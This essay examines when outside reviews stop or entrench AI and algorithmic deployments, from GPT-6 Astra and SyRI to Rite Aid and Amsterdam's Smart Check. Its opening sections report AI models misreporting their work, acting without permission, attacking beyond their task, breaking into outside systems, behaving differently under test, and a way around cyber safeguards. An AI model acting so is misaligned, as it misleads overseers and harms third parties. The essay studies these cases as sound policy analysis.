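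An outside test of Astra's hacking ability was less alarming than OpenAI's internal tests. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts watched the model develop working attacks on a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI put Astra in the top risk category and released it in September, first to a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers had access to the strongest cyber abilities.

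GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of restraint. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, and it was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing and calls it a rare case.

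The second of these faults resembles one that AISI had found a few weeks earlier in GPT-6 Astra, which went beyond the limits of its task. OpenAI released Astra and defended it by saying that it respected restrictions better than Sol, but dropped GPT-6.1 because it had regressed. The two faults may have differed in severity, and no published test compares them directly. Still, both decisions fit a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one. Such a rule prevents backsliding, but it would let a company release a model with a serious fault as long as the previous model's fault was worse.

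| Model | Adverse finding | Who found it | Change | Did outsiders retest it? | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Frequent scheming in an early version | Apollo | Further training | Not with Apollo's tests | General |
| GPT-5.5 | A way around the cyber safeguards | AISI | New safeguards | Yes, but not AISI | General |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Review of the developer's risk report | METR | None before release | Not applicable | Already general |
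| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks beyond the task in simulation | AISI | General monitoring, no specific repair described | No, but AISI was studying the result further | Staged, then general |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Leap in hacking ability | Anthropic | Restricted access | Not applicable | Narrowed; similar model general in June |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and unauthorized action | OpenAI | Dropped | Not applicable | Withheld |

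GPT-6.1 never went on sale, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the same month, acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. Stopping one version is a real restraint, and customers waited longer for a more capable model, but it is more like a carmaker scrapping a prototype than like the Dutch court's order against a benefits algorithm.

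### Why were the decisive tests internal?

Developers may be more willing to listen to their own staff than to outsiders. They also have more control over a problem that nobody else has seen, since they can cancel a model without having to explain why they ignored anyone's advice.

A more ordinary explanation is that a developer's own staff test the model first and know more about it. They can examine it for months, read its reasoning and compare it with earlier versions. If they find a fatal fault, the developer may never send the model to outside testers. Because the models that outsiders test have already passed internal checks, we would expect outside tests to lead to few cancellations even if developers took them very seriously.

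Outsiders can also influence an internal decision without making the decisive finding. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 after a summer of public reports about AI systems acting without permission, when its own break-in at Hugging Face was already known. With less public attention, the company might have chosen differently. Staff who expect AISI or Apollo to examine a model also have an extra reason to find its faults first. None of this would appear in a system card as an effect of outside testing.

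To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which tests came first and what each recommended, including for models that were never released. Developers could publish this without the dangerous details. The cases so far show that outsiders' findings lead to repairs and that internal findings can stop a release, but they don't rule out that an outside finding could stop one too.

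### Testing as reassurance

Some researchers argue that testing does more for a developer's reputation than for safety. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. They found that exercises called red teaming differed widely in purpose, in what the testers could access and in what happened to the results. They accepted that red teaming can be useful and that companies may do it well in private, but they argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of protection that may not protect anybody.

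In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. They found that many safety scores rose mainly because models became more capable, so a developer could present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. The study covered standard benchmarks, not outside testing, but a similar problem would arise if a card reported that a new model scored better than an old one on a test that any stronger model would pass.

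Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, made the most general argument, that training can't remove every harmful ability from a model and testing can't find everything that training missed. Training falls short because people give inconsistent feedback, the model may learn the wrong lesson from it, and nobody can list every possible harm. They compared testing a model with testing ordinary software, where the number of routes through a program grows exponentially with the number of choices in it. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no choices has about a quadrillion routes, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take some 36 years. A language model can receive far more different inputs than that.

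Politicians and the public want guarantees anyway. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies instead offer a routine, in which they test a model, train it on the failures, test it again and announce what they did. Each round improves the product, and the routine makes claims of safety acceptable even though the companies never provide a guarantee. It depends on adverse findings, because they give the company something to fix. Power similarly argues that people take comfort from the process of auditing because they can't inspect the work themselves.

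Tests can't guarantee that a model is safe, just as nobody can test an aircraft in every possible wind, but they can still provide useful evidence. If a tester draws 3,000 tasks at random from real use and sees no failure, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. But this calculation depends on the test resembling real use. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and some models behave differently when their input looks like a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder for this reason, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected.

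OpenAI argues that outsiders guard against blind spots and against a company's tendency to confirm what it already believes, and that nondisclosure agreements let it share information it would otherwise keep to itself. It cites gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, as an example. Before releasing the model, OpenAI planned to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Outsiders spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

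That answers the charge of theater better than a general statement about trust does, because readers can check what changed. The GPT-5.5 case also helps answer it, since AISI found a hole in the safeguards that might have gone unnoticed until an attacker used it. But OpenAI also said that outside assessments were meant to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims, and that it hoped they would foster trust. A test can both find flaws and build trust, and which purpose dominates probably depends on what the company has agreed to do if the result is bad.

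The evidence for the reassurance argument is mostly indirect. Neither Feffer and colleagues nor Spelda and Stritecky measured whether customers or officials trusted a model more because outsiders had tested it. Sales of GPT-5.5 might have been just as high if its system card had never mentioned AISI. Researchers could show corporate buyers versions of a system card that report no outside test, a favorable one, or a critical one followed by a repair. If buyers trusted the model most after reading the third version, that would be direct evidence that criticism legitimizes a model.

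### What have developers promised in advance?

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, policies that describe which dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. A framework could give outside tests power over a release, for example by stating that if a tester finds a serious fault, the developer won't release the model until that tester has checked the fix.

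*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect impossible standards.

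Independent oversight was largely missing. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, and often left unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. If nobody inside a company has a duty to act on outside testers' advice, that advice has no defined effect.

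The scores measure written promises, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 although no outsider could have forced it to. But written promises have started to matter legally, since California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. It is hard to catch a company breaking a promise to "consider" something, as it was with the laboratories that tested DNA software under a similarly vague standard.

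The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits and OpenAI with strong external testing. It also urged Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause development that it had weakened in the latest version of its framework. Critics of safety theater would predict roughly this combination of more review and weaker promises to stop. But Anthropic may have made each change for unrelated reasons, and one company is little evidence of a trend.

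Companies have usually responded to inconclusive tests by adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with extra protections. This may have been the right decision in each case, but it made the outcome depend heavily on the protections, which outsiders at AISI could not recheck for GPT-5.5.

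### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission may become a more powerful outside reviewer. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing.

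The EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic cover security, monitoring and "external evaluation", according to remarks by the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office sent them after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. A regulator that can demand documents doesn't depend on what the developer chooses to put in a system card.

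As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was assessing both companies' replies and that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organizations in the EU.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission could argue instead that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, European law would place few limits on a model until its developer puts it on the market, even if the model has already broken into somebody else's computers. If it succeeds, developers would have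 to answer to a regulator for how they run the kind of internal tests that led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1.

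## When has a critical review ended or shrunk a deployment?

Outside critics have sometimes stopped an AI system altogether, and more often than the British police cases might suggest. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which argues that lawmakers should give independent auditors a formal role, begins with what outsiders had already achieved: voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, regulatory action, congressional hearings, and recalls or "radical redesigns" of algorithms.

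The list shows that audits can have large consequences, but not how often they do, because Raji and colleagues were illustrating a point and didn't count the audits that had no effect. It also includes outcomes that differ in their effects. A moratorium constrains a deployment while it lasts, but a hearing changes nothing by itself, and a redesign may leave a company with a product that is easier to sell. One redesign on the list is the improvement in gender classification that followed Gender Shades.

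They also describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, used its critics' methods to promote itself. Clearview claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to the American Civil Liberties Union's method of testing, but left out the legal trouble it faced over how it had collected its photographs of faces.

Two works by Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, concern immigration and education. In August 2020, the Home Office suspended a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, partly based on nationality, after campaigners sued. Officials continued to decide visa applications. The same month, the government dropped an algorithm that had lowered many students' exam grades and used teachers' assessments instead.

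### SyRI in court

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Agencies that wanted to check an area together asked the social affairs minister for a SyRI project. A government data office linked their files and replaced names with codes. A risk model then gave points for suspicious facts, such as a bank balance that had grown very fast, and more points for less common facts. If someone's total reached a threshold, analysts at the labor inspectorate looked at the decoded data and removed what they thought were false alarms. They sent the agencies a "risk report" on anyone left, which could stay on file for two years without the person knowing.

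SyRI grew out of a practice that critics had already attacked. In a project that began in 2005, officials in 65 municipalities compared welfare recipients' water use with their declared living arrangements. After the data protection authority criticized this, investigators built a closed environment, known as the black box, and linked files there instead. An amended law gave SyRI an explicit legal basis from 2014. This looks like a small case of entrenchment, though there is no evidence that the criticism led to the law.

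Several civil society groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8, the right to private life that Ed Bridges relied on in Britain (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). But the judges accepted much of the government's case. They agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, noting that nobody had disputed the government's estimate of €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. They also held that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself.

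The legislation failed because its safeguards were too weak for a system that could draw on so much data. The judges found it "hard to imagine" any personal data that SyRI could not process.

| What the judges found | What might cure it |
|---|---|
| The law kept the risk indicators and the model's workings secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check them | Publication, or other safeguards that make up for the secrecy |
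| Agencies had no duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them | Individual notice |
| Agencies had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, and nobody could verify that the model wasn't biased against poor people or immigrants | Independent checks of the model |
| Each agency decided for itself whether a project needed its data | Independent review before each project |
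| The privacy assessment was older than the GDPR | A new assessment, perhaps for each project |

The judges weighed benefits against intrusion, as Bridges had wanted the British court to do, but they ruled only on the legislation "in its current form". They didn't say that the intrusion would be too great whatever the safeguards. Most of the faults look fixable, at least on paper, although publishing the risk indicators might have helped people evade them.

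The remedy was also narrower than the headlines suggested. The court declared that the act's section on SyRI had no binding effect, but it left in place the preceding section, which lets the same agencies exchange data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the government to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected.

SyRI never came back, partly because it had never worked well. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), a letter to the lower house of parliament, the responsible junior minister, Tamara van Ark, said she would not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved itself as a way of fighting fraud. Agencies had started only five projects since 2015, none were still running, and no agency had asked for a new one for some time. In one of the five, in Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI produced 41 risk reports that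 played no part in the investigations, according to a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer. The British police, by contrast, strongly wanted to keep their cameras.

### What took SyRI's place?

In the same letter, van Ark wrote that she wanted to develop a new instrument, and that ordinary risk-based checks and the work of the LSI should continue. The LSI is the steering group through which the agencies had run joint investigations since 2003. Its legal basis is the section on data exchange that the court had left in force.

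Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how investigative journalists asked the city of Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. The city did so only in Overvecht, a low-income neighborhood, with the national benefit and tax authorities. The journalists then found similar projects in dozens of other poor neighborhoods. Agencies combined data on water and electricity use, relationships, vehicles and debts. One risk indicator was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. Some projects used a model from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

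Tijmen Wisman, who chairs one of the groups that had sued, said that after the ruling "these practices simply continued". These projects were legally distinct from SyRI but did much the same job, possibly with fewer formal safeguards. The rules the court struck down had at least listed the permitted types of data and limited how long agencies could keep it.

The journalists' findings led to a second restriction. In November 2023, ministers told parliament that the LSI would start no new neighborhood projects until it had finished a new privacy assessment. Lighthouse Reports' *Automating Distrust* describes this as a halt to all such projects, but the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2023) states that projects already under way would continue, as would investigations into particular types of fraud. A later letter published by the Staten-Generaal,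 the Dutch parliament, describes the LSI as still operating.

A newer Dutch data-sharing law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, took effect on March 1, 2025, and sets conditions for four existing partnerships that deal with matters such as organized crime, money laundering and complex social problems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The LSI isn't one of the four, so the act doesn't replace SyRI, but it gives similar data sharing a firmer legal basis in neighboring fields. Members of the coalition that defeated SyRI opposed the act, and one of them, Privacy First, called it a recipe for another benefits scandal. The coalition was already writing to the cabinet about the bill in May 2020, so it is hard to say whether the SyRI ruling shaped the law much.

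The ruling had some effect beyond SyRI. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began reviewing its own fraud systems in response, and that many municipal councils questioned the legality of local fraud systems. It also mentions that the tax service stopped using a fraud detection system, but that followed an investigation by the data protection authority.

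### Rite Aid's cameras

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid built its database partly from poor security camera images and didn't tell customers about the system, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid* (2023) reports that staff wrongly accused people on the basis of "thousands" of false matches. The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) says the errors particularly affected women and people of color.

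Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. It agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell its outside partners to delete them too. A company that kept the algorithms could more easily start again. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* adds that Rite Aid would need a program to monitor the risks if it wanted to use such systems later. The burden of proof would then be on the company, whereas a shopper would normally have to show that a system had caused harm.

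The FTC had more leverage than usual, because it could also accuse Rite Aid of violating an earlier settlement over data security. But the company had little left to defend. WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* notes that Rite Aid had used the system only until July 2020, the month Reuters published an investigation of the cameras and Rite Aid told the news agency that it had switched them off. Journalists therefore probably did more than the FTC to end the deployment, and the FTC's order kept it from restarting.

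Meyer (2023) points out in *Rite Aid ‘left its customers facing humiliation,’ says FTC* that Rite Aid had also gone bankrupt two months before the settlement. It closed its last stores in October 2025, about three years before the ban would have expired, so nobody will find out whether it would have brought the technology back.

The order doesn't bind other retailers. A competitor could use the FTC's list of failures to work out how to run such a system lawfully, much as Australian shops can now use the privacy regulator's guidance after the Bunnings case.

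### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam invited criticism of its welfare algorithm before using it on anyone. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to flag new welfare applications for investigation, a job that caseworkers did by hand. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, though they could involve checks of bank records and unannounced home visits. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a higher share of cases and save €2.4 million a year. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, but not gender, nationality or age.

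Deloitte, a consulting firm, and the city's Personal Data Commission approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates that advises the city, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to leave out age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It said the experiment should stop, but the city rejected this objection.

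In the first test, in May 2022, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Figures in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that the model looked more unfair by some measures than by others.

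| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model can't perform equally for both on every measure. The difference may itself reflect bias, because officials decided which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that those judgments were partly subjective.

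Amsterdam chose the second measure, so that each group would bear a similar share of needless investigations. In training, its data scientists then gave more weight to past cases in which a Western applicant had deserved investigation or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This removed most of the gap by nationality but widened one between full-time parents and other applicants.

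In summer 2023 the city tried the corrected model on live applications. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others. Investigations mostly increased, but those the model prompted were barely more likely to find a problem than those caseworkers started. In late November the city shelved the project.

Lighthouse Reports suggests the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias was harder to explain. We can't tell which failure mattered more, since the city might have given a biased model another chance if it had saved €2.4 million a year.

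Outside criticism only partly explains why Amsterdam stopped Smart Check. The strongest outside objection came more than a year before the pilot, and the city overrode it. The decisive evidence came from the city's own tests. But when the team began working on the bias, it knew that failure would mean cancellation, and the city had written in its public algorithm register that it would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. Earlier Dutch scandals probably made those promises easier to keep.

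Someone still has to choose which applications to investigate. When the city tested its caseworkers for comparison, it found they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often, roughly the pattern the corrected model later showed.

### The 2020 pauses in police sales

A police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis on May 25, 2020, and protests spread across the United States. On June 8, IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. On June 10, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year. On June 11, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress had regulated it.

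Raji and colleagues treat the moratoriums as a result of outside scrutiny, which seems partly right. Gender Shades had come out more than two years earlier, and the companies had responded by improving their products or disputing the tests. If audits alone could have stopped the sales, the companies would probably have acted in 2018 or 2019. The protests best explain why three competitors acted within four days.

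The audits help explain why the companies gave up this particular product. The protesters objected to police violence and racism in general, and technology companies sold the police many other things. Amazon, for example, kept the partnerships between police departments and Ring, its doorbell camera business. Facial recognition was an easier target because researchers had published evidence that it worked worse on darker-skinned people. It may also have been fairly easy to give up, especially for IBM, which had removed the feature from its public service the year before.

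These policies are voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check how strictly the companies apply them in 2026. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft's condition depends on a national law that Congress has not passed. IBM's withdrawal had limits. In 2023 it signed a contract worth about £55 million for a British Home Office system that matches faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and did not support mass surveillance. American police departments could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI.

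### Did the function end too?

All of these cases count as victories for the critics if we track only the named systems, but fewer do if we track the jobs those systems did.

| Case | Who could stop it | What ended | What happened to the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | A court | The legal basis for SyRI | Agencies profiled poor neighborhoods under another section of the same act |
| Rite Aid | The company, then the FTC | The system, with a five-year ban | No known replacement before the stores closed |
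| Smart Check | The city | The model | Caseworkers still choose whom to investigate |
| Police sales | Each company | Sales to American police, with exceptions and conditions | Other suppliers continued to sell |

Whether an agency kept the feature people objected to is a better measure of a review than whether it kept doing the job. A welfare office has to check some claims, and few of its critics think otherwise, so continued checking doesn't prove that a review failed. In Amsterdam, the critics objected to a computer scoring applicants, and the scoring stopped. The groups that sued over SyRI objected to agencies secretly combining data about people they had no particular reason to suspect. Agencies kept doing this for years, and the later limits on it were partial.

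Data-driven profiling by the Dutch government as a whole seems to have grown despite these defeats. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) quotes the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, an official advisory body, as describing an "explosive growth" in linked government datasets. Sennay Ghebreab, whose research lab Amsterdam had consulted about Smart Check, also says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that profiling has increased in recent years. In May 2026, the commission called for a halt to the use of data-driven profiling against fraud and crime until safeguards were in place, but it can only make recommendations, so its call does not yet constrain the government.

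The commission complained that political debate deals with isolated incidents and seldom asks whether profiling is a suitable method in general. It also thought the government had paid too little attention to earlier criticism. In 2023, for example, an appeals court ruled that Dutch border police could not use skin color to choose whom to check, but the government treated this as a decision about one case, with no bearing on its data-driven profiling.

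## Which conditions decide between entrenchment and constraint?

In 2020, courts ruled against the British police's live facial recognition and the Dutch SyRI system, mostly for faults that better rules could have fixed. The police rewrote their rules and then scanned far more faces, but the Dutch government abandoned SyRI. Seven conditions might explain why such cases end differently.

| Condition | What it means | What should favor constraint instead |
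|---|---|---|
| Curable fault | The deployer can fix the fault and keep the system's purpose and scale | The fault is part of how the system works |
| Purpose left out | The review doesn't ask whether the system should exist | The reviewer rules on that question |
| No power to stop | The reviewer can't order the deployer to stop | The reviewer can, and may do so again later |
| Own remedy | The deployer decides what counts as a fix | Someone else decides |
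| Later approval | Another court, regulator or tester accepts the repaired system | Nobody rechecks it, or it fails the recheck |
| Staying power | The deployer can pay for appeals, new tests and more repairs | One defeat uses up its money |
| Sponsor | A politician, executive or major customer wants wider use | Nobody powerful wants to defend it |

These conditions overlap. For example, a sponsor often pays for the appeals, and a deployer that writes its own remedy will probably choose one that keeps the system at full scale.

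### A simple model

A small model, with invented numbers, can illustrate when a critical review leaves a deployer better off. Let V be the value of the deployment to the deployer, q the chance that somebody would have stopped it if there had been no review, and r the chance that somebody stops it after the review and repair. The repair costs C, and the deployer keeps a share g of the original value. The deployer gains from the review when

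(1 − r)gV − C > (1 − q)V.

Suppose V is 100, q is 0.3 and C is 10.

| Situation | Calculation | Value to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.7 × 100 | 70 |
| Repair keeps full use, r falls to 0.05 | 0.95 × 100 − 10 | 85 |
| Repair cuts use to 60%, r falls to 0.05 | 0.95 × 60 − 10 | 47 |
| Repair keeps full use, but the reviewer keeps a real power to stop it (r = 0.5) | 0.5 × 100 − 10 | 40 |

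If the deployer keeps full use, the inequality simplifies to (q − r)V > C. The fall in the chance of being stopped, multiplied by the value of the system, has to exceed the cost of the repair. A deployer that was already unlikely to be stopped therefore can't gain much. If q had been 0.05, even a perfect repair would have been worth only 5, half its cost. Small deployers also do worse. If V is 20 and the other numbers are unchanged, the review leaves the deployer with 9 instead of 14.

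A review can leave a deployer worse off and still make its system harder to remove. If the repair cost 40, the deployer would be left with 55 and would have preferred no review, but the chance of being stopped would have fallen from 30% to 5%. Anthropic may be in this position after paying $1.5 billion over pirated books.

The model also gives reason to doubt that criticism helps a deployer more than praise. A clean review that left r at 0.05 would involve no repair costs and be worth 95. The critical review is worth more only if people trust a repaired system so much more that the chance of being stopped is at least 10 percentage points lower than after a clean review.

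Most of the seven conditions affect one of these quantities. Curable faults and self-designed remedies keep C low and g high. Leaving out the purpose, lacking the power to stop the system and approving it later tend to lower r. A sponsor makes V larger and may push g above 1, which means the system grows. Staying power matters only over several rounds, and the model covers only one.

Its most serious omission is the public. Suppose a benefits system does claimants 60 units of net harm while it runs. Without a review, it has a 0.7 chance of surviving, so the expected harm is 42. With a review and repair, that chance rises to 0.95. If the repair cuts the harm to 20, the expected harm falls to 19, and both the deployer and the claimants are better off. If the repair cuts it only to 50, the expected harm rises to 47.5, because the system is still harmful and is now more likely to survive. With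 these chances, a repair has to remove about 26% of the harm to offset the higher chance of survival. If the system does more good than harm, its survival itself benefits the public.

The model also leaves out effects on other deployers, who may copy the repair or drop similar plans. Because nobody can observe q or r directly, we can't use the model to determine whether a particular police force or company gained.

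### Repeat players

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) influentially explained why some parties do well out of the legal system even when judges treat everyone fairly. He divided parties into one-shotters and repeat players, although most fall somewhere in between. A one-shotter, such as someone injured in a car crash, rarely goes to court and may have a lot at stake. A repeat player, such as an insurance company, expects many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run.

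A repeat player can therefore care about the rule a judge lays down as well as the money. It can settle cases that seem likely to produce a bad rule and fight those that seem likely to produce a good one. A one-shotter has no next case and will usually take the money. Over time, the cases that become precedents tend to favor repeat players. Galanter described the argument as speculative, but cited suggestive figures on the American government. Its lawyers appealed only about a tenth of the defeats they could have taken to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, only slightly more than the roughly two-thirds that appellants won in general.

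The British police cases fit this argument fairly well. South Wales Police accepted its defeat in *Bridges*, when an appeal might have produced a stricter ruling on proportionality. The Met paid Shaun Thompson to settle his claim over his treatment, but it fought his challenge to its rewritten policy and obtained a precedent.

*Bartz* fits less well. The settlement protected the favorable ruling on training from an appeal, but Anthropic faced enormous damages, and Galanter expected a party with that much at stake to act like a one-shotter and avoid the worst outcome.

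Galanter thought the argument also applied to regulation, and cited a study of parking rules near a pier. The rules came to suit the shipping company and the dockworkers, who were always there, better than they suited visitors. Meta has a similar advantage over its users, because it deals with the Irish regulator year after year, while most users object once, if at all.

Campaigners can become repeat players too, as *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* emphasizes. Big Brother Watch and noyb have fought many cases. But campaigning can weaken a person's evidence in court. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges in the Thompson case excluded or gave no weight to much of Silkie Carlo's evidence because she had taken on the role of an advocate.

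*A Classic at 25* makes the broader objection that doing well in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life. The SyRI case supports this view, because the Dutch state lost but its agencies went on profiling poor neighborhoods.

### Deciding what to disclose

Deployers also influence reviews by choosing which facts to publish. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) presents a formal model of a company that can publish good news about its environmental record and hide the bad. In the model, an activist sometimes investigates and punishes the company for hiding bad news, but not for the bad result.

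The same reasoning could apply to AI tests. Suppose a company might have results from two tests, one for accuracy and one for bias. Each pass adds 1 to its market value and each failure adds nothing. Investors think it has an 80% chance of passing each test, but it has passed one and failed the other. They don't treat silence as proof of failure, because they know the company may not have its results yet. Under Lyon and Maxwell's equations, the company's best choice of which results to disclose depends on how often investors expect it to know a result.

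| What the company publishes | Value if it knows each result half the time | Value if it knows each result 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pass, with no threat of punishment | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Only the pass, with an expected penalty of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nothing, with the same threat | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both kinds of company publish only the pass if there is no threat. Under the threat, the well-informed company publishes both results, because investors would assume that silence meant failure, while the less-informed company publishes nothing. More generally, once the penalty is high enough to rule out selective publication, a company stays silent if its chance of success is above 1/(2 − k), where k is the chance that it knows a given result. That threshold is about 67% for the less-informed company and 91% for the well-informed one.

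The threat of an audit reduces misleading disclosure, but it can also lead companies to disclose less overall, especially those with good reputations that know little about their own systems. The New York employers that didn't post their hiring audits may be an example, although they may have feared lawsuits more than punishment for hiding results. Lyon and Maxwell didn't model the fear of lawsuits.

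Lyon and Maxwell also describe a real case of selective reporting. Between 1995 and 2003, American electric utilities in a voluntary federal program reported cutting their greenhouse gas emissions, but their actual emissions rose, while utilities outside the program cut theirs. The program let a company report its successful projects and leave out its total emissions, much as an AI company can publish only the one test it passed.

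The model leaves out repair. The company can't lie or improve its record, and the activist follows a fixed rule. The model therefore helps explain what reviewers find out, but is less useful for explaining whether a system stays in use after they find a fault.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, "yes" means that a condition expected to favor entrenchment was present. The entries are rough judgments. If a case had several reviewers, the entries mainly describe the critical one, but approval from any later body counts.

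| Case | Curable fault | Purpose left out | No power to stop | Own remedy | Later approval | Staying power | Sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British police, live facial recognition | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entrenchment |
| Meta's AI training in the EU | Mostly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entrenchment |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Training on firmer footing, piracy ended |
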